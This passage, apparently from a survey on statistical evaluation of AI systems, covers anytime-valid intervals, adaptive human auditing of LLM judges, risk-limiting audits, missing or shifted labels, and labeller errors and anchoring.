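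With the same 300 clean transcripts, the largest possible bet against a candidate sabotage rate $\mu$ multiplies the gambler's money by $1/(1-\mu)$ after each clean transcript and loses everything at the first failure. After all 300, the gambler has reached \$20 for every rate above 0.99%, which matches the exact bound. A more careful gambler puts half the money on this bet and spreads the rest over smaller bets that would survive a failure. The clean transcripts then rule out all rates above 1.2%. Being able to look after every transcript and continue after a failure therefore raises the bound by about 0.2 percentage points in this example.

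A confidence sequence adds more width when failures are common. In a simulation with 10,000 outputs and about 2,000 labels, described below, the final interval of a confidence sequence was 5.4 points wide, while a fixed-sample interval from the same method was 3.4 points wide. Because width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the confidence sequence would need about two and a half times as many labels to match the fixed-sample interval. An evaluator who needs only four looks can instead compute a 98.75% interval at each one. Each interval is 27% wider than a 95% interval, but still relies on the normal approximation.

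### Adaptive auditing with unreliable judges

The simulation comes from *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026), which is by a different group from the translation study by Gao, Sicilia and Shi. In its method, AAELI, outputs arrive one at a time and several cheap judges score each one. AAELI uses active sampling to choose outputs for human labelling, with a minimum probability of selection for each output. It uses earlier human labels to predict how variable the human verdict on each output is, and learns from past cases how strongly to adjust for the judges' scores. Each bet depends only on earlier data, so the game stays fair at the true mean, however bad the judges are.

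In the simulation, targeting the labels in this way took 10.4% fewer labels than labelling at a uniform rate to reach a final interval width of six points. Labelling the outputs the judges were unsure about did roughly as well as the uniform rate, and labelling those they disagreed on did much worse.

Gao and colleagues then damaged the three judges in separate tests, each compared with the same competing methods.

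- They shifted all the scores upwards, by enough to turn a predicted 50% chance of a good verdict into 82%.
- They gave the judges more shared noise, which raised the correlation between their errors from about 0.16 to 0.82.
- They made all three judges respond the wrong way round to a hidden quality of the output, on the same 8% or so of cases.

In all three tests, coverage stayed above 95% throughout the stream, and AAELI needed the fewest labels. The coverage result was expected because the proof makes no assumption about the judges, so the tests mainly check the implementation. The third test is still a useful example, since agreement among the judges would not have revealed the failure they shared. But a failure on 8% of cases is not rare. Uniform labelling at the same budget would include about 160 such cases, compared with about two if the failure affected 0.1% of cases.

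On real data the savings were similar. One target was the rate at which DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with human votes on Chatbot Arena (about 62%). To get an interval ten percentage points wide, AAELI needed about 870 human labels, and the best competing anytime-valid method needed about 1,100.

By the textbook formula, though, a simple random sample of about 360 labels gives an interval of that width without a judge, provided the evaluator fixes the sample size beforehand. Anytime validity requires more extra labels here than the judges save. Those labels are worthwhile if labelling is continuous or if someone will act on early results. For a single report with a fixed budget, the ordinary interval is the better choice.

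The paper lists three simplifications: the population doesn't change over time, the human labels contain no errors, and judge scores are free.

### Stopping early on a fixed pool

*CELEUS* (June 2026) addresses evaluations in which all the test cases are available from the start. It draws one case at a time, without replacement and with a known probability, favouring cases where it expects a large residual. After each draw, it estimates the average error over the whole pool from the labels so far, a surrogate model's predictions for the remaining cases, and the weighted residual of the new case. It uses these estimates in the same kind of betting game. The surrogate has the same role as the judge, so a bad surrogate widens the interval but doesn't bias it.

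The paper uses artificial data to compare the coverage of *CELEUS* with that of Cer-Eval, an earlier method that groups test cases using the results so far and then computes its interval from the same results. Each method stopped once its interval was five points wide. The 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time for Cer-Eval and 2.1% of the time for *CELEUS*.

The paper mainly compares its method with simpler betting methods that are also anytime-valid, using three standard benchmarks. Small language models served as surrogates for larger ones. The table gives the median number of labels needed for an interval five points wide.

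| Method | SST-2 (sentiment) | MMLU (exam questions) | AG News (topics) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic betting, uniform sampling | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| CELEUS without surrogate or targeted sampling | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
| Full CELEUS | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |

The headline saving of 54% to 62% compares the first and last rows. Between 62% and 82% of that saving already appears in the middle row, which has no surrogate, so this part comes from better use of the fixed pool. The surrogate and targeted sampling together save another 18% to 37%. As with AAELI, an ordinary random sample of known size would need fewer labels, at most about 1,540 for this width.

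The guarantee for the wider population assumes that the pool is a random sample from it. The method accounts for this sampling with a Hoeffding margin that depends on the size of the pool and doesn't shrink as people label more cases. The paper acknowledges that the pool can therefore run out before the interval is narrow enough. With the settings in these experiments, a pool of fewer than about 3,500 cases could never give an interval as narrow as five points, even if people labelled every case.

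The experiments also checked candidate values only on a grid. The theorem doesn't cover this approximation, although an appendix gives a safe version. The experiments measured coverage only at stopping, not over the whole sequence. The paper leaves changes in the population to future work.

### Precedents in elections and accounting

Election officials already use random inspection to check machine counts. In a risk-limiting audit, people draw paper ballots at random and, in the most efficient version, compare each one with the machine's record of it. They continue until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. If the reported winner lost, the chance that the audit ends without a full hand count is at most a preset limit, such as 5%. The limit holds whether the cause was a software bug, a badly printed ballot or fraud, because the calculation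 assumes nothing about the machines. Colorado has run these audits statewide since 2017.

The arithmetic for auditing an election is the same as for the clean transcripts. Suppose the reported winner leads by 2% of the ballots. One misread ballot changes the margin by at most two votes, so at least 1% of the ballots must be wrong for the winner to have lost. If that many were wrong, 300 random ballots would be unlikely to all match their records, whether the election was in a town or a large state. An audit that can continue after a mismatch needs a sequential test, which requires slightly more ballots.

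The sample can be this small because the audit only has to confirm the winner, not measure each candidate's share precisely. Similarly, an evaluator who only needs to know whether a system's pass rate is above 75% can stop sampling much sooner than one who wants a narrow confidence interval.

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, applied the idea to accounting. An auditor has a list of a company's transactions with their recorded amounts and wants to know what share of the money is misstated. Inspecting a transaction reveals its true amount. Their method samples transactions with unequal probabilities, for example in proportion to the recorded amount, so that the auditor is more likely to find an error in a large invoice. Because large transactions also count for more in the total, sampling in proportion to the amount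 avoids the extreme weights that very small sampling probabilities can cause.

A model's predictions of which transactions are misstated can guide the sampling or reduce the variance, as a judge's scores do in an evaluation. If the predictions prove useless, the method stops using them. It produces a confidence sequence, so the auditor can stop sampling as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

Both kinds of audit depend on being able to determine the correct result by inspection. A person can usually read a marked ballot, and an auditor can trace an invoice to a bank payment. Experts disagree much more often about whether a long AI answer is good.

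## When the chance of being labelled or tested is not known

An evaluator who draws 400 outputs for labelling may get only 340 labels back, because some raters skip long answers or drop out. A computer drew the outputs with known probabilities $\pi_i$, but nobody set the chance $r_i$ that output $i$, once drawn, would get a label. Output $i$ is therefore labelled with probability $\pi_i r_i$, and the evaluator knows only $\pi_i$. Election auditors rarely have this problem, because they can nearly always find and read the ballots they draw.

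### Four ways to lose a known design

| What happens | Missing probability | What the records can show | What they can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters skip some of the selected outputs | Chance that a selected output gets a label | Topic, length and judge score of the skipped outputs | Whether they are worse than labelled outputs with the same score |
| Runs crash, or a filter removes them | Chance that a task produces an output in the frame | How many runs are missing, if the logs keep them | How good the missing outputs would have been |
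| The frame omits real uses | Zero for every omitted use | Nothing, without usage data from elsewhere | How the system performs in those uses |
| The evaluator applies old labels to a new system or month | Zero for every new output | Changes in the mix of outputs and judge scores | Changes in the judge's errors |

If the claim is about how often an agent completes a task, a crashed run counts as a failure and needs no rater. An agent that crashes on 10% of tasks and passes 81% of the rest has a pass rate of 73%, so a report that drops the crashes overstates the pass rate by eight points. But if the testing software caused the crash, the result is a missing value like any other.

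Gaps in the sampling frame are harder to correct for. Suppose a benchmark covers 90% of what people do with a system, and the system is right 81% of the time on that part. Its accuracy over all uses could be anywhere from 73% to 83%, depending on how it does on the other 10%. Labelling every case in the frame would not narrow this range.

### Skipped outputs

In the running example, people would pass 324 of the 400 selected outputs if they labelled them all. Suppose they skip 60, as follows.

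| | Labelled | Skipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge passes | 310, of which people pass 283 | 50, of which people would pass 33 |
| Judge fails | 30, of which people pass 6 | 10, of which people would pass 2 |
| Human pass rate | 85% | 58% |

Losses of this size occur. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes one safety dataset from which 19 of 123 raters (15%) were excluded for failing attention checks. In another dataset, 104 of 1,500 participants (7%) filled in the background survey but never rated anything.

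The average of the 340 labels is 85%, four points too high. Part of the error can be corrected using the records, which show that raters skipped a quarter of the outputs that the judge failed but only 14% of those it passed. Dividing by the estimated response rate for each verdict lowers the estimate to 84.2%. The rest of the error remains because, among the outputs that the judge passed, raters were more likely to skip the bad ones. The correction assumes that outputs with the same verdict are equally likely to be labelled whether they are good or bad. Random sampling would guarantee this, but here the raters chose which outputs to skip.

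A better approach is to draw a second random sample from the skipped outputs. Suppose the evaluator picks 20 of the 60 and pays enough to get all of them labelled. Each then represents three skipped outputs, and all the probabilities are known again. Without the judge, the margin of error is about 4.7 points, compared with 3.8 for 400 complete labels. If some of the 20 also go unlabelled, the same problem remains on a smaller scale.

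An evaluator who can't follow up has to estimate the response rate from the recorded characteristics. The error term $C$, which was zero when the evaluator knew every probability, is then no longer zero. Tan's estimators keep it small only if the model of the response rate is correct and sparse.

### Reweighting labels from another population

Guerdan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) study two of these problems together. Their labels come from a source population, such as crowdworkers rating test conversations, but the claim is about a target population, such as the patients who will use a health chatbot. Some source raters also fail to finish. For each case, $W$ consists of the rater's characteristics and the conversation's content. The judge's score $S$ is a "persona" rating, which a language model gives when told to answer as a person with those characteristics.

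With $N_t$ target cases, none of them labelled, and $N_s$ source cases, the estimator is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\hat m(W_i,S_i) + \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s}R_j\,\hat\beta(W_j)\{Y_j-\hat m(W_j,S_j)\}, \qquad \beta(w)=\frac{\omega(w)}{r(w)}.$$

This is the estimator from the running example, except that the predictions come from the target, the residuals come from the source, and an estimated weight $\hat\beta$ replaces the known $1/\pi_i$. In the formula for $\beta$, $\omega(w)$ is how many times as common a kind of case is in the target as in the source, and $r(w)$ is the chance that a source rater completes a case of that kind. If medical questions are 10% of the source and 30% of the target, $\omega$ is 3 for them. If raters complete 60% of them, each labelled medical answer gets a weight of $3/0.6 = 5$.

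The evaluator has to estimate both functions, with cross-fitting. The interval is valid if the product of their errors shrinks fast enough:

$$\lVert\hat\beta-\beta\rVert\cdot\lVert\hat m-m\rVert = o\bigl(N_t^{-1/2}\bigr),$$

where each norm is a root-mean-square error. Apart from random variation, this product is also the most that the estimation errors can bias the result. Suppose the weights average 1 and are typically off by 0.3, and the predictions are off by 10 points. The bias can then be as large as three points, nearly the whole margin of error from 400 labels.

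The paper's summary says the estimate is valid if either model is "of sufficient quality", but the formal conditions are stricter. They give only rate double robustness, which requires both fitted models to converge to the truth.

Estimating $\omega$ and $r$ separately and then dividing is risky, because a small error in a small $r$ makes a large error in the weight. Guerdan and colleagues instead learn the ratio directly by minimising

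$$\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s}R_j\,\beta(W_j)^2-\frac{2}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\beta(W_i).$$

For any one kind of case, the expected loss is proportional to $r\beta^2-2\omega\beta$, which is smallest when $\beta=\omega/r$. No reference labels enter this loss.

They tested the method on three datasets.

- The first was fully synthetic, with every function known.
- The second used 1,000 real conversations from PRISM, a collection of people's chats with language models. The "human" helpfulness ratings, from 1 to 100, came from GPT-5, which rated each conversation 50 times. Source conversations were about controversial topics, while target conversations had no set theme.
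- The third, DICES, had 300 conversations with 25 real human ratings each, on a four-point scale of harmfulness. Source conversations had a single type of harm and target conversations had several.

In the second and third datasets, the source raters matched the demographics of DICES and the target raters matched those of the US census. The researchers varied how far the two populations differed, how many ratings were missing and how closely the persona ratings followed the human ones. They represented each exchange by 15 numbers derived from a text embedding. The table gives the average coverage, in percent, of nominal 95% intervals, with 40 trials per setting.

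| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100 | 93 | 86 |
| Doubly robust, $\omega$ and $r$ estimated separately | 85 | 82 | 32 |
| Recalibrated PPI | 56 | 66 | 40 |
| PPI++ | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Outcome model alone | 44 | 2 | 4 |
| Weights alone | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Neither version of PPI corrects for differences between the populations, and both assume that labels are missing completely at random. On DICES, dividing one estimate by another did worse than recalibrated PPI, which does not correct for those differences. On PRISM, the estimate from weights alone was 25 points off the true average on a 100-point scale, while the plain average of the source ratings was off by 1.3 points, so most of the combined method's accuracy must come from its outcome model.

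When the probabilities are known, a bad judge only widens the interval, but here it can also reduce coverage. On PRISM and DICES, coverage reached the nominal level only when the correlation between persona and human ratings was at least about 0.65. When Guerdan and colleagues used real language models on DICES, the correlations were lower, for example 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini, and the models with higher correlations gave better coverage.

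Errors can also cancel by luck. In the synthetic data, some competing methods improved as more ratings went missing, because the remaining source cases happened to resemble the target. An evaluator would see only the improved agreement and might conclude that the method was sound.

All of this assumes that a given kind of rater gives a given kind of content the same ratings in both populations, that dropping out doesn't depend on the rating once $W$ is known, and that every kind of target case occurs in the source. Guerdan and colleagues leave violations to future work, so the coverage figures measure how well the method estimates its weights when these assumptions are roughly right.

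### Old answers and old calibrations

Developers often have logs of an old system's labelled answers and want to know how a new system would score. In principle, they can weight each old answer by the new system's probability of writing it, divided by the old system's probability. Both probabilities come from the models, so the design appears to be known.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested importance weighting with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five configurations of Llama models. One configuration was a copy of the old system with a different random seed, so every weight for it should have been 1, giving an effective sample size of 100% of the data. The computed weights gave 26%. For the other three new configurations, the effective sample size was below 1%. Smoothing the weights raised these figures above 80%, but the resulting estimates ranked pairs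 of systems correctly only 47% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

The smoothing could not help much because the old system rarely wrote answers like those of the new systems. Landesberg and Narayan defined a region that contains 90% of a new system's answers and found that only 19% to 49% of the old answers fell inside it. They recommend generating fresh answers and having the judge score them, a method that ordered 94% of pairs correctly. However, a calibration fitted on the old system to turn judge scores into expected labels may not work on the new one.

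If $f$ is the old calibration, its bias on the new system is exactly the average residual there:

$$E_{\text{new}}[Y]-E_{\text{new}}[f(S,X)] = E_{\text{new}}[Y-f(S,X)].$$

The test collects 50 to 200 reference labels for the new system's outputs and checks whether the average residual differs from zero. The copy, a larger model and a version with a different system prompt all passed. A configuration that gave deliberately unhelpful answers failed, with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a system fails, the method reports no score for it unless the evaluator recalibrates. The reference labels came from GPT-5 and the judge was GPT-4.1 nano, so the experiment tests whether a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one rather than for people.

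A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. With residuals like those in the running example, a test with 50 labels would detect a five-point bias 17% of the time, and one with 200 labels about half the time. Landesberg and Narayan warn that errors in different subgroups can cancel in the average and suggest checking the residuals separately across the range of scores. The calibration may also change over time, so they advise repeating the test on fresh labels.

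The evaluator can add the new labels' average residual to the calibrated score and report the margin for the corrected score, rather than use the labels only for a pass-or-fail test. This is the average correction from the running example, and 100 random labels would give a margin of about seven points. Running the test and then reporting the old calibration's narrower interval would not account for biases that the test was too small to detect. Landesberg and Narayan prefer recalibration to this shift because the shift corrects only the overall mean.

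They also measured what happens when the share of positive labels changes. The test set was about 51% positive. A calibration fitted on data that was 30% positive gave scores 14 points too low, and one fitted on 70% gave scores 14 points too high. The Rogan-Gladen formula stayed within 0.7 points throughout. It also did so with old labels and a new system, provided the judge's error rates held steady. When the shares matched, calibration was more precise, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 3.2 for the formula.

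### Judge errors that depend on what the agent did

Error rates are unlikely to stay constant for agents, which work through long sequences of actions and tool calls, called trajectories. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, November 2026) cites an analysis of AgentRewardBench, which has expert labels for web agents. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of trajectories, but 18% to 48% among the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and it does not establish that length itself causes the drop.

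Suppose an evaluator measures a judge's sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$ on old trajectories. On a new agent's trajectories they average $q_1'$ and $q_0'$. With $J=q_0+q_1-1$, the bias of the Rogan-Gladen estimate in a large sample is

$$B=\frac{\theta(q_1'-q_1)+(1-\theta)(q_0-q_0')}{J}.$$

Suppose a judge had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 on old trajectories. A new agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, but its trajectories are long, and the judge detects only half of its successes. The formula gives a bias of −26 points, so the reported success rate is 34%. An agent with a true rate of 45% and trajectories like the old ones would rank above it. A majority vote over repeated calls to the judge can make this worse. If one call detects 40% of the successes on long trajectories, the majority of three independent calls detects 35%.

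The obvious fix is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of trajectory. This works if the judge has the same error rates on a given kind whichever agent produced the trajectory. For every kind that the new agent produces, the old labels must also include both successes and failures, and the judge must be informative.

If some kinds of trajectory have no old labels, the data determine only a range for the success rate. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, the covered trajectories contribute 44.5 points to the success rate. The other 20% could all be failures or all be successes, so the rate lies between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate is 52.5%. Extending the error rates of short trajectories to the rest gives 43.1%, which is impossible because it is below the 44.5 points from the covered trajectories alone.

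Describing trajectories in more detail quickly leaves too few labels for each description. Ameur and colleagues divided trajectories into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools. They used the overall error rates for any kind with fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures.

| Old labels | New agent's trajectories with enough old labels | Average error, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
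| 600 | 21% | 18.8 |
| 1,200 | 42% | 15.8 |
| 2,400 | 64% | 11.9 |
| 4,800 | 80% | 7.7 |

Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's own trajectories gave an average error of 1.8 to 2.0 points. The paper does not report the number of labels, so we can't compare the costs.

The fresh audit uses the same estimator as the running example, so it needs correct human labels, separate random draws with known probabilities above a fixed minimum, and a prediction for each trajectory made without using that trajectory's label. For a claim about the agent in general, the tasks must also be independent draws from the population of tasks.

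The last condition is easy to violate. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories, where tasks from one repository tend to succeed or fail together. Treating the tasks as independent led to a false claim of a difference in 19% of trials, compared with 3.5% when they treated each repository as one unit.

In the main test by Ameur and colleagues, with four agents and 250 repetitions, correcting every agent's score with the same pair of error rates gave 95% intervals that contained the true value 1.6% of the time, even though the old error rates were exact. This correction never ranked the four agents correctly. The intervals from two versions of the random audit contained the true value 93.9% and 95.0% of the time. The data were partly simulated, with error rates that varied by trajectory, so the correction was bound to do badly, and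 how badly depends on the design of the simulation. Ameur and colleagues still want to test the method on real agents with live judges.

### Learning the judge's bias from earlier models

A developer may want a score for a new model on the day of its release, before anyone has labelled its answers. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, estimate the judge's error from earlier models that both people and the judge have evaluated. (Lezhi Tan is not the Tan who constructed the high-dimensional intervals.)

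For each earlier model, the evaluator computes a gap, which is the human score minus the judge's score. If the new model is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that every ordering of the models is equally likely, its gap is equally likely to have any rank among all the gaps. With 72 earlier models and a target of 90%, the evaluator adds the third-smallest gap to the new model's judge score to get the lower limit, and the third-largest gap to get the upper limit. If the judge gives the new model a win rate of 55% and those gaps are −2 and +1.2 points, the interval runs from 53% to 56.2%. The limits are infinite with fewer than 19 earlier models for a 90% interval, or fewer than 39 for a 95% interval.

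This version covers the score that a particular set of human votes would give. For the win rate in the wider population, the method also widens the interval to account for sampling error in the judge's score and in each gap.

Tan and Zrnic tested both versions on 280,737 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, leaving out each of 73 models in turn. When they treated the judge's votes as human votes, their nominal 90% intervals contained the human win rate for 19% of models. The wider version's intervals contained it for all 73, with a typical width of 6.7 points. The narrower version's contained it for 91.8%, with a width of 3.2 points. But leaving out one model at a time means calibrating partly on models released after the one being tested, which a developer can't do on release day.

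The method assumes that models are exchangeable instead of relying on a random draw of outputs, and the evaluator doesn't control which models get built or when. Tan and Zrnic prove that if exchangeability holds only roughly, coverage falls by at most an amount that depends on how much the distribution of the gaps changes when the new model swaps places with an earlier one. Nobody can measure that change for a model that has no human labels. Giving more weight to earlier models that resemble the new one can reduce the loss of coverage, if the evaluator knows which ones do.

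Even with perfect exchangeability, the 90% coverage is an average over new models. If one model in ten is unusual, the intervals could miss the true value for all of those models and still meet the guarantee. An evaluator worried about a particular model would learn more from a few hundred labels of its answers. Tan and Zrnic also show how to combine an interval based on those labels with the one based on exchangeability, by computing each at a higher confidence level and reporting the overlap.

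### Bounds for what the data cannot settle

When an assumption is untestable, the evaluator can report how far the result would move if it were wrong. In the example with 60 skipped outputs, let $k$ be how many times more likely a good output is to get a label than a bad one. People passed 289 of the 340 labelled outputs and failed 51, so the pass rate in the full sample is

$$\frac{289}{289+51k}.$$

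If $k$ is 1, the rate is 85%. The true value of $k$ here is 1.33, which gives the correct rate of 81%, and a $k$ of 1.5 would give 79%. The rate could be as low as 72% if people would fail all 60 skipped outputs, which corresponds to a $k$ of about 2.2, or as high as 87% if they would pass all 60.

The evaluator doesn't know $k$, but may be able to argue about its size. For example, allowing for sampling error, the claim that the system's pass rate exceeds 75% holds if $k$ is below about 1.4. A reader who thinks raters avoid bad answers more strongly than that should reject the claim. Twenty follow-up labels would be more convincing than an argument about $k$.

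Outside knowledge can narrow a range in the same way. In Ameur and colleagues' example, 20% of the trajectories had no usable old labels. If experience with similar tasks justified assuming a success rate between 20% and 60% for those trajectories, the range for the overall success rate would narrow from 44.5–64.5% to 48.5–56.5%. The narrower range is only as reliable as the assumed limits of 20% and 60%.

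Ameur and colleagues apply the same idea to panels of judges without any human labels. If the judges' errors are independent given the trajectory and the true result, two judges agree more often than chance only because both track the truth, and the covariance of their verdicts is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S_1,S_2)=\theta(1-\theta)J_1J_2.$$

Three judges that each do better than chance give enough equations of this kind to solve for the success rate and each judge's accuracy. But judges often share mistakes, particularly if they are built on the same model, and shared mistakes make them look more accurate than they are.

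In an example with a true rate of 52.5%, assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2%. Allowing for half of the actual dependence gave a range of 45.7% to 54.7%, and allowing for all of it gave 41.3% to 59.7%. The three judges' verdicts can't show how much dependence to allow for. Ameur and colleagues say the limit on dependence has to come from another source, such as human labels or a range fixed in advance. Without such a limit, they would report a curve of results for different amounts of dependence and refuse to rank the agents.

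Rankings need the same caution when each score is a range. Ameur and colleagues rank one agent above another only if its lowest possible score exceeds the other's highest, and they report the range of ranks each agent could have. In 1,000 simulations where the true scores were 2.5 points from the middle of their ranges, the reported ranges of ranks always included the true ranks. Rankings based on the midpoints did so only 3.7% of the time.

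## When the human label is itself wrong

So far, we have assumed that every label we received is correct. Suppose instead that the labellers in the running example never reject a good output but pass a fifth of the real failures. They pass 81% of the outputs overall, as before. If $\theta^*$ is the true pass rate, then $0.81 = \theta^* + 0.2(1-\theta^*)$, so $\theta^*$ is 76.25%. The corrected interval, 77.6% to 84.4%, doesn't contain $\theta^*$, even though the labellers were right about 95% of the outputs.

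### What the random draw leaves uncorrected

In the proof that a wrong judge causes no bias, the judge's predictions cancel and the average label remains, along with any errors in the labels. Let $f$ be the share of bad outputs that labellers pass, and $g$ the share of good outputs that they fail. As the number of labels grows, the estimate converges to

$$E[Y] = \theta^*(1-g) + (1-\theta^*)f, \qquad\text{so the bias is}\qquad (1-\theta^*)f - \theta^* g.$$

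Here the bias is $0.2375 \times 0.2$, or 4.75 points, and it does not depend on the judge's accuracy. A judge that was right about every output would score the system at 76.25%, and the correction would raise that to 81%.

Buying more labels narrows the interval around the wrong value.

| Labels | Typical interval | Intervals that contain 76.25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 74.2% to 87.8% | 72% |
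| 400 | 77.6% to 84.4% | 21% |
| 1,600 | 79.4% to 82.6% | practically none |

When failures are rare, even a small labelling error rate can account for most of the measured failure rate. Suppose 0.1% of an agent's transcripts contain sabotage, and labellers catch all of it but also flag 0.5% of the clean transcripts. The audit will then report a sabotage rate of about 0.6%, six times the true rate.

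### Why causal inference seldom faces this

Tan's guarantee holds even when the outcome model is wrong, but it assumes the recorded outcome is correct. That was reasonable for his intensive-care data, where the outcome was 30-day survival. Other trials have outcomes that are harder to measure. *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) points out that randomization protects against confounding and wrong models but "cannot remove potential bias resulting from measurement error in the outcome".

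Comparisons are safer than single scores if the labellers' error rates are the same for both systems. Labelling errors then shrink the measured gap between the systems, as a judge's errors do, to $1-f-g$ times the true gap. With the labellers above, a true gap of ten points would be measured as eight, and the better system would still come first.

Labellers' error rates may differ between systems, though. In a trial, a treatment can make the outcome easier or harder to detect, and blinding doesn't prevent this. Similarly, one system may write so fluently that people overlook more of its mistakes. If labellers miss a fifth of the failures from one system and two fifths from another, and both have a true pass rate of 76.25%, the audit gives the first 81% and the second 85.75%.

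### Mistakes, defensible disagreement and answers nobody can check

The formula treats each output as having one correct verdict. This makes sense when a labeller has misread a date or overlooked a wrong dosage, because a more careful person could find the mistake, but less so when labellers are judging whether an answer is helpful or toxic.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study criteria that allow several valid interpretations. They distinguish between real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of forcing raters to choose one option when they find several reasonable. Suppose half of all raters think an answer clearly passes, 10% think it clearly fails, and 40% find both verdicts reasonable. If three quarters of the undecided raters choose "pass", the answer gets 80% passes. If three quarters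 choose "fail", it gets 60%. The raters' opinions are the same either way, but a judge that resolves such ambiguity differently from people will appear to make errors.

The first version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* tested how indeterminacy affects which judge is selected, using five commercial models that rated the toxicity of online comments. The judge selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for indeterminacy. The proposed remedy is to let raters mark every option they find reasonable.

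When people disagree, an audit can still estimate the chance that a random rater passes a random output, provided it draws both raters and outputs at random from a stated population. This chance is not the same as the share of outputs that most raters would pass. If 30% of raters find each comment toxic, the average toxicity rating is 30%, but no comment is toxic by majority vote. One label per comment is enough to estimate the average rating, but not the share of comments that most raters find toxic.

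The choice of raters can change the result. In data that Mehrotra and colleagues used, men rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments on a five-point scale at an average of 1.77, and women at 1.58. An evaluator who hired mostly men would report a higher average than one who hired mostly women, even if no rater made a mistake. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore estimate a separate average for each group.

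Experts disagree too. In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026), three experts rated 69 records of an agent's work on mapping and environmental problems as good, partial or poor, without knowing the judge's scores or which system had produced each record. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.67). Alpha between pairs of experts ranged from 0.53 to 0.59, and alpha between the judge and each expert was 0.55, 0.64 and 0.57.

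The judge therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. This is good evidence that it could stand in for one expert on this task, but it doesn't show that the judge or the experts were right. All of them graded against the same reference solutions, so an error in a reference could mislead everyone. Some of the disagreement was probably legitimate. For four of the benchmark's 101 problems, the experts who wrote the reference solutions proposed incompatible methods. On a question about water quality, two relied on satellite images and the third accepted only measurements at the water intakes.

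The hardest cases are answers that no available person can check. If 5% of outputs contain a security flaw too subtle for any labeller to see, the audit overstates the pass rate by five percentage points, even though the labellers may agree perfectly. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that people already find it difficult to check the facts in AI outputs. An evaluator can plant known flaws among the outputs to measure how many the labellers miss, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

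### Labels that follow the judge

If labellers see the judge's verdict, even as help with a difficult task, its errors can enter their labels. The correction then no longer removes those errors.

In the running example, the judge passed 44 outputs that people failed and failed 8 that people passed. Suppose the labellers had seen the judge's verdicts first and adopted them in half of each group. The disagreements would fall to 22 and 4, and the average residual would shrink from −9 points to −4.5. The corrected score would be 85.5% instead of 81%, halfway back to the judge's raw score of 90%. The margin of error would shrink from 3.4 points to 2.4, and measured agreement would rise from 87% to 93.5%, even though the estimate had become worse. If labellers always adopted the judge's verdict, the corrected score would equal the raw score and the margin of error would be zero.

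Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how GPT-4's suggestions affect human labels in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The workers marked which themes appeared in quotes from community conversations, and five people read each quote. The majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested when the workers could not see the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could, depending on how the screen presented them.

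Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. Its average F1 score (maximum 1) was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers accepted also rose, from 8% without help to 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. High agreement between labellers is therefore weak evidence of accuracy if they have all seen the same suggestion. The workers weren't experts and the themes were subjective, so specialists checking facts might be less easily swayed.

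People also defer when the model is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Participants who saw the model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the suggestion was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on the questions the model got right. It rose by 5 points on the questions the model got wrong, but that increase was not statistically significant.

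The simplest protection is to have people label before they see any score. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues varied whether participants judging defendants received AI advice before or after making their own judgment, and found that wrong advice affected their verdicts (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 2024). The essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites this work as evidence that people who see the system's assessment first usually go along with it, even when it is wrong. Even when the score is hidden, labellers know the judge's verdict if they know that a batch contains only outputs it flagged. An evaluator who oversamples flagged outputs should therefore mix them with the others in random order.

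Warning labelers that the AI can be wrong may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning made non-experts in a simulated medical task adopt less of an AI's bias. But an evaluator who can hide the model's verdict from labelers has no reason to rely on a warning.

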